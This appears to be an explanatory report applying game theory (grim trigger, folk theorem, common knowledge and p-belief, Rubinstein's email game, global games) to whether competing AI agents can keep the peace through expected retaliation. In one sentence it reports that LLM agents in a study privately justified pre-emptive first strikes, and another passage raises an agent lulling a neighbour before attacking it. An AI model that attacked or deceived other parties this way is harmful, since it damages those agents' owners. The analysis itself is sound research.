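# Can AI agents keep the peace through expected retaliation when the rules are not common knowledge?

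## Restraint that rests on expected retaliation

An agent is deterred when it could gain by harming another but holds back because it expects the victim or a third party to retaliate. Economists and strategists have studied deterrence mostly among states, armed neighbours and competing firms. It may also come to matter among AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals on someone's behalf with little supervision. If two such agents work for different owners, compete for the same money or computing power, and have no court or police force between them, the prospect of retaliation may be the only thing that keeps one from sabotaging the other.

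*Restraint* means not harming another agent even when harming it would bring an immediate gain. *Retaliation* means that the victim or a third party responds to harm by making the agent that caused it worse off.

Giving each agent good aims does not remove the problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two agents that each provide half of a service, where the lower-quality half determines the quality of the whole. Each agent cares almost entirely about overall quality but gets a small bonus if its own half is the worse one. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other slightly, and the only equilibrium is the lowest possible quality.

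Game theorists have shown that purely self-interested agents can sustain restraint if they meet repeatedly. The proofs usually assume that everyone knows the payoffs, the past acts and the rules for punishment, and knows that everyone else knows them. AI agents from different developers, reading different logs, may share little of this knowledge.

### The base game

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) presents a very simple model of conflict. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to be peaceful or to attack. If both are peaceful, each receives a payoff and they meet again in the next period. The first attack ends the peace permanently, and each agent then receives a lump sum representing everything that follows, including the fighting.

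Suppose each agent gets 1 for each period of peace. An agent that strikes a peaceful opponent gets F = 8 in total. If both strike at once, each gets W = 3. An agent that stays peaceful while the other strikes gets S = 0.

Comparing these sums with peace requires discounting later payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff in the next period counts for 0.9 of the same payoff now, one in the period after that for 0.81, and so on. The factor can stand for impatience, or for a 10 percent chance after each period that the two never meet again. Lasting peace is then worth V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

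| Payoff to this agent | The other is peaceful | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This agent is peaceful | 1 now, and 10 in total if peace lasts | 0 |
| This agent attacks | 8 | 3 |

The lump sums in the table include the effect of retaliation. Suppose that striking a peaceful agent gives the striker 5.3 in that period and the victim −2.7, and that each agent gets 0.3 in any period when both attack. Suppose also that after the first strike both attack forever, which is worth 3 from the next period on. The striker then gets 5.3 + 0.9 × 3 = 8 and the victim gets −2.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 0. If the victim instead ignores the strike and returns to peace, the striker gets 5.3 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.3. That is more than the 10 it would get from never attacking, so in this game an agent gains by striking unless others retaliate.

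The strategy behind these numbers, called the grim trigger, is to stay peaceful until someone attacks and then attack forever. Chassang and Padro i Miquel point out that a repeated game with such strategies translates directly into their form, in which one attack ends the game.

A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its own. Two agents that both play the grim trigger are in such an equilibrium. Keeping the peace is worth 10, and striking now is worth 8. Striking after one period of peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and longer waits bring the total closer to 10 but never reach it. In general, peace is an equilibrium exactly when F is at most V for both agents. This condition doesn't depend on W or S.

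Mutual attack is also an equilibrium. If the opponent is sure to attack, attacking gives 3 and staying peaceful gives 0. These payoffs don't depend on how valuable peace is, so making peace more attractive never removes this equilibrium.

Restraint here depends a good deal on patience. If the discount factor falls to 0.85 and the per-period payoffs stay the same, lasting peace is worth about 6.7 and a first strike 7, so restraint collapses even between agents with perfect knowledge of each other. The break-even discount factor for these payoffs is 0.86, not far below the 0.9 of the base game.

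### How much doubt restraint can bear

In the peaceful equilibrium each agent is certain that the other will be peaceful. Real agents rarely have that certainty. Suppose an agent gives probability q to an attack by the other in this period, and expects lasting peace if the period passes quietly. Its two options are worth:

- peaceful: (1 − q) × V + q × S
- attack: (1 − q) × F + q × W

Staying peaceful is at least as good when (1 − q)(V − F) ≥ q(W − S), which rearranges to

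q ≤ (V − F) / ((V − F) + (W − S)) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

The *tolerated doubt* is the highest probability of an attack by the other agent at which restraint is still an agent's best choice. Here it is 0.4, where both options are worth 6.

Two quantities determine how much doubt about the other's restraint an agent can tolerate and still stay peaceful. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the first, F − V, the *predatory incentive*. It is what an agent gains by attacking one that would have stayed peaceful, here −2, a loss. They call the second, W − S, the *pre-emptive incentive*. It is what an agent gains by attacking one that is about to attack it, here 3. Whether peace is an equilibrium depends only on the predatory incentive. If the victim's payoff S fell to −5, peace would still be an equilibrium, but the tolerated doubt would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

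In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski argue that the standard theory of cooperation ignores the payoff an agent gets when it cooperates and its partner cheats. When they include that payoff, cooperation often looks implausible. Their test is risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two equilibria, like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher expected payoff for an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. In the base game, such an agent expects 5 from peace and 5.5 from attack, so peace fails the test even though it is an equilibrium. This becomes important when the agents judge the situation from different information.

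The figure of 0.4 assumes that the first quiet period settles the doubt, for instance about whether the other agent plays the grim trigger or always attacks. It is too high if the same chance of attack recurs every period, because lasting peace is then worth less than 10. With a recurring risk of 3 percent a period, staying peaceful throughout is worth about 7.6 and striking now about 7.9. The break-even is roughly 2.6 percent, so an agent that would stay peaceful despite a large one-time doubt may still strike because of a small recurring risk.

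LLM agents have expressed this kind of fear. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), they played a game with the same structure and sometimes justified a first strike as a precaution in their private reasoning.

### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

The classic results on how far expected retaliation can go in general are known as the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the version most people cite. It covers any outcome that the players could bring about together and that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others can force on it. If the players care enough about the future, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game produces that outcome.

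Everyone follows a plan backed by a threat. If one player departs from the plan, the others keep that player's payoff low for long enough to cancel what it gained.

Punishing an offender lowers the punishers' own payoffs, so they need a reason to go through with it. One solution is to punish any punisher who shirks, then anyone who fails to punish the shirker, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin note that if players discount future payoffs, these later punishments may have to grow harsher and harsher, which may be impossible. For two players, their solution is to have both hold down each other's payoffs for a fixed number of periods after any departure from the plan, then return to it. With three or more players, they reward those who carried out the punishment. This requires payoffs that can reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender. Manea (2016), in the MIT lecture notes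 *Repeated Games*, gives the extreme case, where punisher and offender have identical payoffs and no such incentive exists.

The base game uses a simpler punishment, which Fudenberg and Maskin credit to James Friedman. After a player deviates, everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium of the single-period game, which here is mutual attack. The victim fights back because that is its best reply to an opponent that will keep attacking, which makes the threat self-enforcing.

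Expected retaliation is a weaker deterrent if the agents can negotiate a truce after the first strike. At that point both would do better to stop fighting, since peace from then on is worth 10 to each and war only 3. If both foresee a truce, the attacker has little to fear. Chassang and Padro i Miquel leave renegotiation out of their model, so its results may not apply to agents that can talk.

Restraint also depends on the agents not knowing which period is the last. If they know, they attack in that period because there is no future peace left to protect. Expecting this, they also attack in the period before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small probability that a player is "irrational" in the right way can restore cooperation in a long finite game, but different kinds of irrationality support different outcomes.

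The theorem's main gap is that it permits too many outcomes. Suppose that, with the per-period payoffs given earlier, agent A strikes agent B every tenth period and B does not retaliate. A then averages 1.43 per period and B averages 0.63, which is less than B would get under full peace but more than the 0.3 it would get from permanent war. If both agents are patient enough, the theorem covers this arrangement just as it covers full peace. It also covers arrangements with payoffs only slightly better than those of permanent war.

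The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the agents play. Conitzer and Oesterheld worry that each agent will play its part in whichever equilibrium suits it slightly better, and that the resulting combination of strategies will be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. They also report that cooperation was brittle in earlier work by Moon and Conitzer, who studied agents on a network where news of a defection passes from neighbour to neighbour. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from all of the agents to none.

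### Norms, mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A *norm* can settle the choice. Here, a norm means a rule, upheld by the agents themselves, about which acts they may not commit and how they may punish those acts. Two possible norms for the base game are "Nobody strikes" and "A may strike in every tenth period." If A strikes in period ten, B should respond with war under the first norm, but would be breaking the peace by doing so under the second. An observer can't tell from the strike alone which norm applies.

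A norm helps only if the agents know it, and it matters a great deal what they know about each other's knowledge. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) is a class whose instructor will be late. Suppose each student has heard this privately. Every student knows it, so it is *mutual knowledge*, but each may think that she alone knows. Then one student says out loud that the instructor told him he'd be late. Now every student knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. The fact is now *common knowledge*, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

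Even agents that only want to avoid a fight have reason to care about such a long chain, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A should stay peaceful only if it thinks B probably will, and B will only if it thinks the same of A. So A must judge what B believes about A, then what B believes A believes about B, and nothing in the payoffs stops this regress. The entry's example is a couple who have lost each other in a department store and must each guess where the other will look. Common knowledge of what both will do settles every level at once. When agents follow a particular equilibrium on that basis, philosophers call it a Lewis-convention, after David Lewis.

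Restraint may not need the whole infinite chain in which everyone knows the rules, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Weaker substitutes exist, such as common p-belief, which replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p" at every level.

### The argument as a set of premises

With these terms in place, the case for lasting restraint among AI agents comes down to five premises:

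1. The victim or someone else who could respond notices the harm.
2. They know which agent did it.
3. They see the act as a violation of the norm.
4. Retaliation is worth carrying out for those who would have to do it.
5. Each agent expects all of this of the others.

If all five conditions hold and the agents care enough about the future, an agent considering an attack foresees the loss and holds back. The base game assumes the first four conditions and meets the fifth by making its whole structure common knowledge among the agents. Each kind of missing knowledge undermines a different step of the argument.

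Premise 1 fails when agents see different events. The victim may not notice the harm, or it may notice when no bystander does, in which case its retaliation looks to the bystanders like an unprovoked attack. Premise 2 fails when an attacker can hide its identity, because the victim knows that someone harmed it but doesn't know whom to retaliate against. An agent may not even know who else is around. For that case, *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) derives a break-even probability similar in kind to the tolerated doubt.

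In the base game, an attack is worth 8 to the attacker if it leads to war and 14.3 if nobody notices it or can trace it. Expected retaliation therefore deters an attack only if the chance that it will be noticed and traced is at least about 68 percent.

Premise 3 can fail in two ways. The agents may follow different rules, so that one agent's routine act is another's offence. Or they may agree on the rule but disagree about reputations. Many norms permit harming an agent that has broken the norm, which is called *justified punishment*. If A thinks C is an offender and B thinks C is innocent, A will see its own strike on C as upholding the norm, but B will see it as a violation and may punish A. An observer who shares A's opinion of C may then punish B.

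When agents don't know each other's payoffs, they can be less confident that premise 4 holds. Whether B would fight back depends on how much B would lose by fighting, and A may not know that. A also can't tell whether B prefers peace to striking first. Even if B is willing to retaliate and content with peace, A could still attack because it guessed wrong about B.

Premise 5 therefore deserves the most suspicion. It can fail even when the other four are true. Every agent may be watchful, well informed, clear about the rule and ready to respond, but restraint can still break down if one agent doubts that the others are, or doubts that the others believe it is.

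### Four meanings of "stable"

Writers on cooperation call it stable in several senses, and the same arrangement can pass one test and fail another.

In the folk theorem, an outcome is stable if it is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no agent gains by departing from it alone. Peace in the base game is stable in this sense, since an agent gets 10 by keeping the peace and 8 by breaking it. This test is a useful but limited guide to behaviour. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from laboratory experiments in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games where each player does better by defecting in any single round. Cooperation was more likely when the payoffs and the expected length of the game made it an equilibrium, but that alone was not enough to produce it.

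A more demanding sense, *survival under small doubts*, requires that restraint remain each agent's best choice even when the agent is slightly unsure of the other, or of what the other has seen. The tolerated doubt measures how much uncertainty an agent can have before restraint stops being its best choice, but it leaves out how one agent's doubt adds to the other's.

*Resistance to invading strategies* is a property of populations. Suppose a population of grim-trigger agents, matched at random into long-lasting pairs, comes to include a share x of agents that always attack. Grim-trigger agents then earn 10(1 − x) on average and attackers 8(1 − x) + 3x, so the attackers earn less as long as they make up under 40 percent of the population. Agents that are always peaceful and never retaliate can weaken this resistance. As long as nobody attacks, they earn the same as grim-trigger agents, so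 nothing keeps them from becoming more common, and a long peace can thus wear down the readiness to retaliate that produced it. An attacker paired with one of these pacifists earns 5.3 per period, or 53 in total. Once pacifists make up more than about 4.4 percent of an otherwise grim-trigger population, a newly arrived attacker earns more than the peaceful majority.

A population of attackers is not similarly vulnerable to a lone grim-trigger agent, because that agent opens peacefully and gets 0, while the attackers get 3 from one another.

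The remaining sense is *persistence under learning*, meaning that agents learning from experience arrive at restraint and stay there. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007) reports experiments in which human subjects cooperated less as they gained experience if cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could be, experience did not always increase cooperation. Artificial learners had a worse record, according to Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 summary. Standard learning algorithms playing repeated games with one another tended to settle on mutual defection even though cooperative equilibria were available. Researchers had by then begun to design algorithms that find the better equilibria.

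## Common knowledge and the weaker kinds of shared belief

Common knowledge is a very strong condition for restraint, so it matters how much weaker a substitute can be.

David Lewis developed the idea of common knowledge in 1969 to explain how conventions hold. In his account, some public state of affairs gives everyone reason to believe a fact, and reason to believe that the others have the same reason. Robert Aumann gave economists a mathematical version in 1976, which *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) restates. In this version, each agent's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups of states that the agent can't tell apart. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives an equivalent test, which uses chains of states. Each chain starts at the actual state, and each step leads to a state that some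 agent can't tell from the one before. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that such a chain can reach, however long the chain is.

### Why unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge

Mutual knowledge is the first level, at which every agent knows the fact. At the second level, every agent knows that every agent knows it, and common knowledge includes all such levels. Some tasks require only a fixed number of levels. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, k children in a group have muddy foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that she is. The muddy children can prove it the k-th time he asks, which requires exactly k levels of knowledge of what he announced.

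The coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978, needs every rung. Two generals on separate hilltops will win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. (Attacking plays the part here that restraint plays in the base game, since it pays only if the other side does it too.)

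If some exchange of messages were enough for a safe joint attack, there would be a shortest such exchange. The general who sends its last message attacks without knowing whether the message arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other must attack even if the message didn't arrive. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, so it wasn't the shortest, which is a contradiction. Sending no messages doesn't work either, because the generals start without a plan.

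More generally, Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may stop arriving at any time, and an agent that hears nothing can't rule out that its own messages were lost, then nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. They also show that a fact can become common knowledge only if every agent's information changes at the same moment, which practical computer networks can't guarantee. Some facts can still be common knowledge. If all agents can read one clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Agents may also have shared a fact since before they joined the system, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means.

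This result is less damaging to restraint than it seems, because the generals insist on certainty. An agent in the base game stays peaceful as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is at most 0.4, its tolerated doubt. That condition seems easy to meet if only one message in a hundred is lost.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which even a very large number of confirmations does not substitute for common knowledge. Two players must choose between courses of action, but only one of them learns which game they are in.

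The example also applies to a notice that a norm is in force. Suppose a norm against striking has a 50% chance of being in force. If it is, both agents would retaliate, and the payoffs are those of the base game. If it isn't, nobody retaliates, so striking leads to no later losses and gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. Against a peaceful agent, a strike yields 5.3 for the period instead of 1, and against an attacker it yields 0.3 instead of −2.7.

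Only A learns whether the norm is in force. If it is, A's mail system sends B a notice, B's system automatically confirms receipt, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability e, say 0.01, so on average 99 messages arrive before one is lost. Each agent then sees how many messages it has received and chooses between peace and attack.

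Consider an agent whose latest message has had no answer. Either that message went astray, which has probability e, or it arrived and the answer went astray, which has probability (1 − e)e. Given the silence, the probability that its own message never arrived is

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 / (2 − e).

With e = 0.01, this is 0.5025. It exceeds one half no matter how rare losses are, because the agent's own message could have been lost before any reply was sent. The same figure appears in Oyama's (2015) lecture slides, *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*.

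Restraint now unravels from the bottom:

1. If the norm is not in force, A attacks.
2. If B has received nothing, it thinks there is a 99 percent chance that no norm is in force, so it attacks.
3. If A knows of the norm but has no confirmation, it gives probability 0.5025 to B's having received nothing and therefore attacking. That is more than 0.4. Even if B is sure to be peaceful otherwise, peace is worth 4.98 to A and attack 5.49, so A attacks.
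4. If B has received the notice and nothing more, it gives probability 0.5025 to its confirmation having gone astray. A would then be in the position of step 3 and attack, so B attacks too.

The same reasoning applies to three or more messages. Two agents that have confirmed the norm to each other through fifty rounds still both attack, although each would have preferred peace. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing and with larger groups of players who meet in public but never all at once. It may still hold if players can choose whether to communicate.

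The unravelling depends on the payoffs, because step 3 works only if 1/(2 − e) is greater than the tolerated doubt. If a first strike is worth 6 instead of 8, the tolerated doubt rises to 4/7, or about 0.57, and A can stay peaceful without any confirmation as long as no more than one message in four is lost. There is then an equilibrium in which A holds back once it knows of the norm and B holds back once it has the notice, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium too. When losses are rare, 1/(2 − e) is close to one half, so this peaceful equilibrium requires a tolerated doubt of at least about one half. That is the risk-dominance test, which peace fails in the base game.

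It also depends on how far the agents reason. To conclude that it should attack after fifty messages, an agent has to work through the steps for every smaller number and expect the other agent to do the same. If it assumes that an agent with the notice will be peaceful, and reasons only five steps from there, it finds a reason to attack after two or three messages but not after fifty. People seldom complete such inductions. An agent that reasons further is therefore more dangerous in this game, at least if the other agent is known to reason equally far.

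Agents that follow simpler rules also have to interpret silence. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, simulated a network of agents that spread rival pieces of information and formed views about which items the others knew. Replies could get lost. When senders often heard nothing and took silence for rejection, the whole population arrived at one common view. When they took silence for acceptance and there were many rival items, most agents ended up with unrelated ideas of what the group shared. The agents followed fixed updating rules and faced no threat of attack, so the result concerns how a shared understanding spreads, not whether acting on it would be wise.

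### Common p-belief

Rubinstein's agents know a fact, know that they all know it, and so on for many levels, but not for every level. Common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet proposed in 1989, requires every level but replaces knowledge with belief of probability at least p.

Common p-belief has an equivalent definition that takes only two checks, instead of one for each of infinitely many levels of belief about others' beliefs. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, every agent gives probability at least p to its having happened. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, every agent believes the fact with probability at least p.

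Suppose a registry sends the notice separately to A and to B and asks for no confirmation. Each copy is lost with probability 0.01, independently of the other. An agent that receives the notice assigns probability 0.99 to the other having received it. "Both have the notice" is therefore 0.99-evident, and when it happens the norm is common 0.99-belief. Neither agent knows that the other knows, yet they are much better placed to coordinate than the agents with fifty confirmations. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) uses such a mediator, which informs two players symmetrically. The players can then coordinate on the riskier but better outcome if messages fail rarely enough. The limit on the failure probability depends on the payoffs, and for the registry and the base game it is 0.4.

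In the base game, common 0.6-belief is enough for peace to be an equilibrium. An agent with a tolerated doubt of 0.4 should stay peaceful if it believes the other will do so with probability at least 0.6. Suppose each agent is certain of its own payoffs and plans to be peaceful whenever it is common 0.6-belief that the base game's payoffs apply to both. When that condition holds, each agent believes with probability at least 0.6 that it also holds for the other, and therefore that the other will be peaceful, so peace is its best choice. Oyama presents the general form of this argument. The argument proves that an equilibrium with restraint exists, but the agents may still end up in the equilibrium where both attack.

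In the mail game, the agents never reach even common 0.5-belief. Any candidate for the p-evident event must include a lowest number of messages. An agent at that number assigns probability 1/(2 − e) to the other agent being just below it, and therefore assigns less than one half to the event.

Morris reports a bound that he and Atsushi Kajii proved for values of p below one half. It applies to events made up of one condition for each agent that the agent can check for itself, such as "A has the notice and B has the notice." If such an event fails with probability x, then it fails to be common p-belief with probability at most x(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). In the version of the game where a first strike is worth 6, restraint needs only p = 3/7, which makes the bound 4x. An event of this kind with probability 0.99 is then common 3/7-belief with probability at least 0.96, whatever the details of who knows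 what. No such guarantee exists when p is one half or more, and Morris constructs events with probability as close to 1 as one likes that are never common p-belief. In the base game, then, restraint needs more than a norm that is almost certainly in force and that each agent almost certainly knows.

The wording of the definition matters. Morris gives an example with six equally likely states and an event that holds in states 1, 2 and 3. A recognises states 3 and 4 but can't tell 1 from 2 or 5 from 6. B can tell only whether the state is among 1, 3 and 4 or among 2, 5 and 6. Suppose the state is 3. A is certain of the event, and B gives it probability 2/3. A knows that B believes it, B gives probability 2/3 to A's believing it, and this alternating chain continues without end at the 0.6 level. But the event is not common 0.6-belief, because that requires both agents to believe that both believe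 it, and so on. Both believe the event only in states 1 and 3. In state 1, A gives probability only 1/2 to both believing it, so both believe that both believe it only in state 3. B never gives state 3 a probability above 1/3, so the next level fails.

Restraint in equilibrium depends on the stricter notion, in which each agent must believe that *both* believe. Morris shows that the weaker, alternating notion instead determines where agents end up if they repeatedly choose the best reply to each other's last strategy.

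Common p-belief also leaves room for disagreement. Aumann proved that two agents who start from the same prior beliefs can't hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1993) shows that if the probabilities are only common p-belief, they can differ by up to 1 − p. At p = 0.6, two agents' probabilities that a third has broken the norm could differ by 0.4. Agents from different developers may not share a prior, in which case their probabilities could differ by more.

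All of this concerns agents that must infer each other's behaviour from what each of them knows. If A knew that B would play the grim trigger, A would stay peaceful whatever B knew about A. One level of knowledge about strategies would then be enough, provided both agents had it. Other joint tasks require more. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) used a logic that separates these levels to show that agents can solve the binary consensus problem, in which they must settle on one of two values, only if their strategies are common knowledge. They also analysed a position in the cooperative card game Hanabi where a player can safely make a certain move only if she knows that her partner knows her strategy, because otherwise the partner may misinterpret the move. Something similar may hold for retaliation meant to teach a lesson, because an agent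 that doesn't know the punisher's rule won't learn the lesson.

### Learning a norm from private experience

Agents may also learn that a norm is in force without being told, by watching what happens to those who break it. If they each see different incidents, each may become sure of the norm but not sure that the others are. Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson call it *common learning* when private experience does produce approximate common knowledge, meaning common p-belief for p arbitrarily close to 1.

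Their 2008 paper found that common learning follows from individual learning when each observation can take only finitely many values. Roughly, if an agent's long record of observations looks typical of a world with the norm, the agent expects the other agent's record to look typical too. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, call the case of infinitely many possible values more mysterious. They also show that common learning can fail on a network even with the simplest observations.

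In their model, each agent needs to coordinate only with its neighbours. Each receives one private signal about the state of the world, which is right with a fixed probability above one half, and then sees the signals of everyone within a given distance. In this report's terms, the state is whether the norm is in force, and restraint benefits an agent only if the norm is in force and all its neighbours hold back too. As the viewing distance grows, every agent becomes almost certain of the state, but whether agents can act on that knowledge depends on the shape of the network.

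Agents on a line may not be able to keep the peace this way. Each agent sees all but one of the signals that its neighbour to the right sees. If a distant agent's evidence points against the norm, it attacks. The agent to its left can't see the last signal its neighbour sees, and must allow for the possibility that this signal leads the neighbour to attack. If signals are right 55 percent of the time, the chance of this is at least 0.45. That exceeds a tolerated doubt of 0.4, so this agent attacks too. The same reasoning applies to each next agent along the line, eventually including agents with overwhelming evidence for the norm. With these numbers attack is the only equilibrium, and seeing further along the line doesn't help. With more accurate signals this particular proof would no longer apply, but for any accuracy short of certainty, some payoffs would make agents cautious enough for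 the peace to fail again.

On a two-dimensional grid, restraint can succeed. As the viewing distance grows, an agent's neighbour sees more signals that the agent doesn't. The agent can't predict any one of these signals, but it can predict very well what share of them will favour the norm. When the viewing distance is large, there is an equilibrium in which nearly every agent holds back if the norm is in force. Surprisingly, this means restraint does better when two neighbours differ by hundreds of observations than when they differ by one.

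Rospuskova and colleagues assume that agents pass on their signals truthfully. That assumption is reasonable when everyone wants to coordinate, but less so when an agent might gain by making a neighbour feel safe before attacking it.

### Whether common knowledge ever exists

Some philosophers doubt that anyone ever has common knowledge, even face to face. The leading argument is Harvey Lederman's sailboat case, which Bozdag and Roy describe and answer in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025). Roman and Columba, two perfect reasoners, are on a game show where they can see each other and a toy sailboat. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. If only one presses, or if the mast is too short, anyone who pressed pays $100. The mast is 300 cm tall, and it seems clear that they have public information that it is taller than 100 cm.

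But nobody judges heights exactly. Suppose the margin of error is 10 cm. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 280 cm tall to Roman. Twenty such steps lead down to 100 cm, where the mast would no longer look taller than the test. So by the chain definition, it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman concludes that because inexact perception is everywhere, common knowledge in this sense practically never occurs.

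Bozdag and Roy accept that this kind of common knowledge fails in the sailboat case, but argue that "out in the open" should be understood through Lewis's account, which requires reasons to believe instead of knowledge. On their reading, there must be a shared situation, here the clear view of the stage and of each other, that meets four conditions. First, if the situation holds, everyone has reason to believe that it holds. Second, anyone with that reason also has reason to believe that the others have it. Third, the situation gives everyone reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Fourth, the agents share standards of reasoning. Together, these conditions produce reasons to believe at every level. Lederman's chain doesn't undermine these reasons, because it links possibilities that the players can't rule out, and a person can have good reason to believe that a mast is 300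 cm tall without ruling out 290.

The reply preserves the ordinary sense of "public", although Bozdag and Roy assume without argument that the view of the stage meets the first two conditions. The reply doesn't settle whether agents should act, because a reason to believe can be strong or weak, and restraint depends on its strength.

The size of the stakes matters more for that question than the definition does. When the mast is tall enough, pressing the button is worthwhile if the other player presses with probability at least 1/11. This is far below one half, so the bound that Morris reports applies, with a multiplier of only 10/9. If both players can be sure that the mast is tall enough on half of all occasions, they have the common belief they need on at least 44 percent of all occasions, so Roman and Columba can do well without common knowledge. In the base game the required probability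 is 0.6, and small errors of perception are more dangerous. If two agents hold back only when the value of peace looks high enough to them, an agent whose reading is right at the cutoff will often think the other's reading is about as likely as not to be below it. The agent then sees only about a one-half chance that the other will hold back, which is less than the required 0.6.

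## Fear of being struck first

Two agents can both prefer peace, and know this about each other, and still fight because each fears a surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling described this fear in 1960 with the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar (quoted in Baliga and Sjöström, 2019, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*). Both want the burglar to leave, but each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so on. Either may then shoot first to protect himself.

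*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) gives a simple formal model of this fear. Each agent may be a bad type that always attacks, and the probability of this is common knowledge. Peace between normal agents is an equilibrium if neither probability exceeds a cutoff. For the payoffs of the base game, the cutoff is 0.4, the same as the tolerated doubt. Both agents must trust each other enough for peace to hold. If B is certain that A is normal, but A thinks B is a bad type with probability 0.5, A attacks. A normal B foresees this and attacks too.

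Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that peace can break down without any bad types. Their agents differ only in how they see the situation, and only slightly. Because the agents judge the situation from different information, each is uncertain about what the other will do. This uncertainty is called *strategic risk*.

### How a small error undoes the peace

In the base game, the payoff from each period of peace is exactly 1. Suppose instead that it varies slightly around 1, with a new value each period. Before choosing, each agent gets a private reading of the current payoff, with a random error of at most 0.01 in either direction. If the period stays peaceful, both agents then learn the true payoff. F, W and S remain 8, 3 and 0.

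When the errors are small, each agent in the most peaceful equilibrium attacks if its reading is below some cutoff and otherwise holds back. Peace usually lasts if the cutoff is well under 1, but the agents attack almost at once if it is well over 1.

If the payoff x were common knowledge between the agents, the cutoff for keeping the peace could be as low as −1. Later peace is worth about 0.9 × 10 = 9, so keeping the peace with a peaceful agent is worth about x + 9, and striking it is worth 8.

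Now suppose that both agents try to attack only when their private readings are below −1. If A reads exactly −1, B's reading is as likely to be lower as higher, so A sees an even chance that B will attack. At this reading A gains nothing from peace even if B is peaceful, so A attacks. Two readings can differ by at most 0.02, and A feels safe only when its own is almost that far above −1. B reasons the same way, so both raise their cutoffs to nearly −0.98. But an agent whose reading is at the new cutoff then sees an even chance that the other's is below it, so the cutoffs have to rise again.

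The cutoff stops rising only when an agent at the cutoff can accept an even chance of being attacked. The highest chance of attack an agent will accept at a reading of x is (x + 1) / (x + 4), which is 0 at −1, 0.4 at 1 and 0.5 at 2. The cutoff therefore climbs to at least 2, well above the usual payoff of 1. In an ordinary period, both agents read about 1 and attack, even though both know that lasting peace would be worth more than a first strike. Once they expect this, later peace is no longer worth 9, which pushes the cutoff higher still.

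More accurate readings don't help. If the errors are ten times smaller, each step is ten times shorter, but the cutoff still climbs to the same value.

The general condition follows from the position of an agent at the cutoff, which thinks the other equally likely to choose either action. For that agent peace is worth (V + S)/2 and attack is worth (F + W)/2. So if the payoff from peace hardly varies and the errors are smaller still, symmetric agents can keep the peace only if

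V − F > W − S.

With common knowledge, peace requires only that F ≤ V. In the base game, V − F is 2 and W − S is 3, so peace meets this condition but fails the strategic-risk test. Peace can last under common knowledge if each quiet period is worth at least 0.8, but under strategic risk each must be worth more than 1.1.

V − F is greater than W − S exactly when the tolerated doubt is above one half. The condition is therefore the risk-dominance test, derived from the agents' errors instead of assumed as a standard. As the errors shrink, attacks on a peaceful agent become extremely rare, but the victim's payoff from such an attack, S, still helps determine whether the agents fight.

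### Why global games select the risk-dominant action

In a *global game*, agents receive slightly different private readings of the payoffs. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the main example in 1993, and *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) uses it as a starting point. In this example, two agents decide whether to join a venture. If both join, each gets θ. An agent that joins alone gets θ − 1, and one that stays out gets 0. When θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both agents to join, and also for both to stay out.

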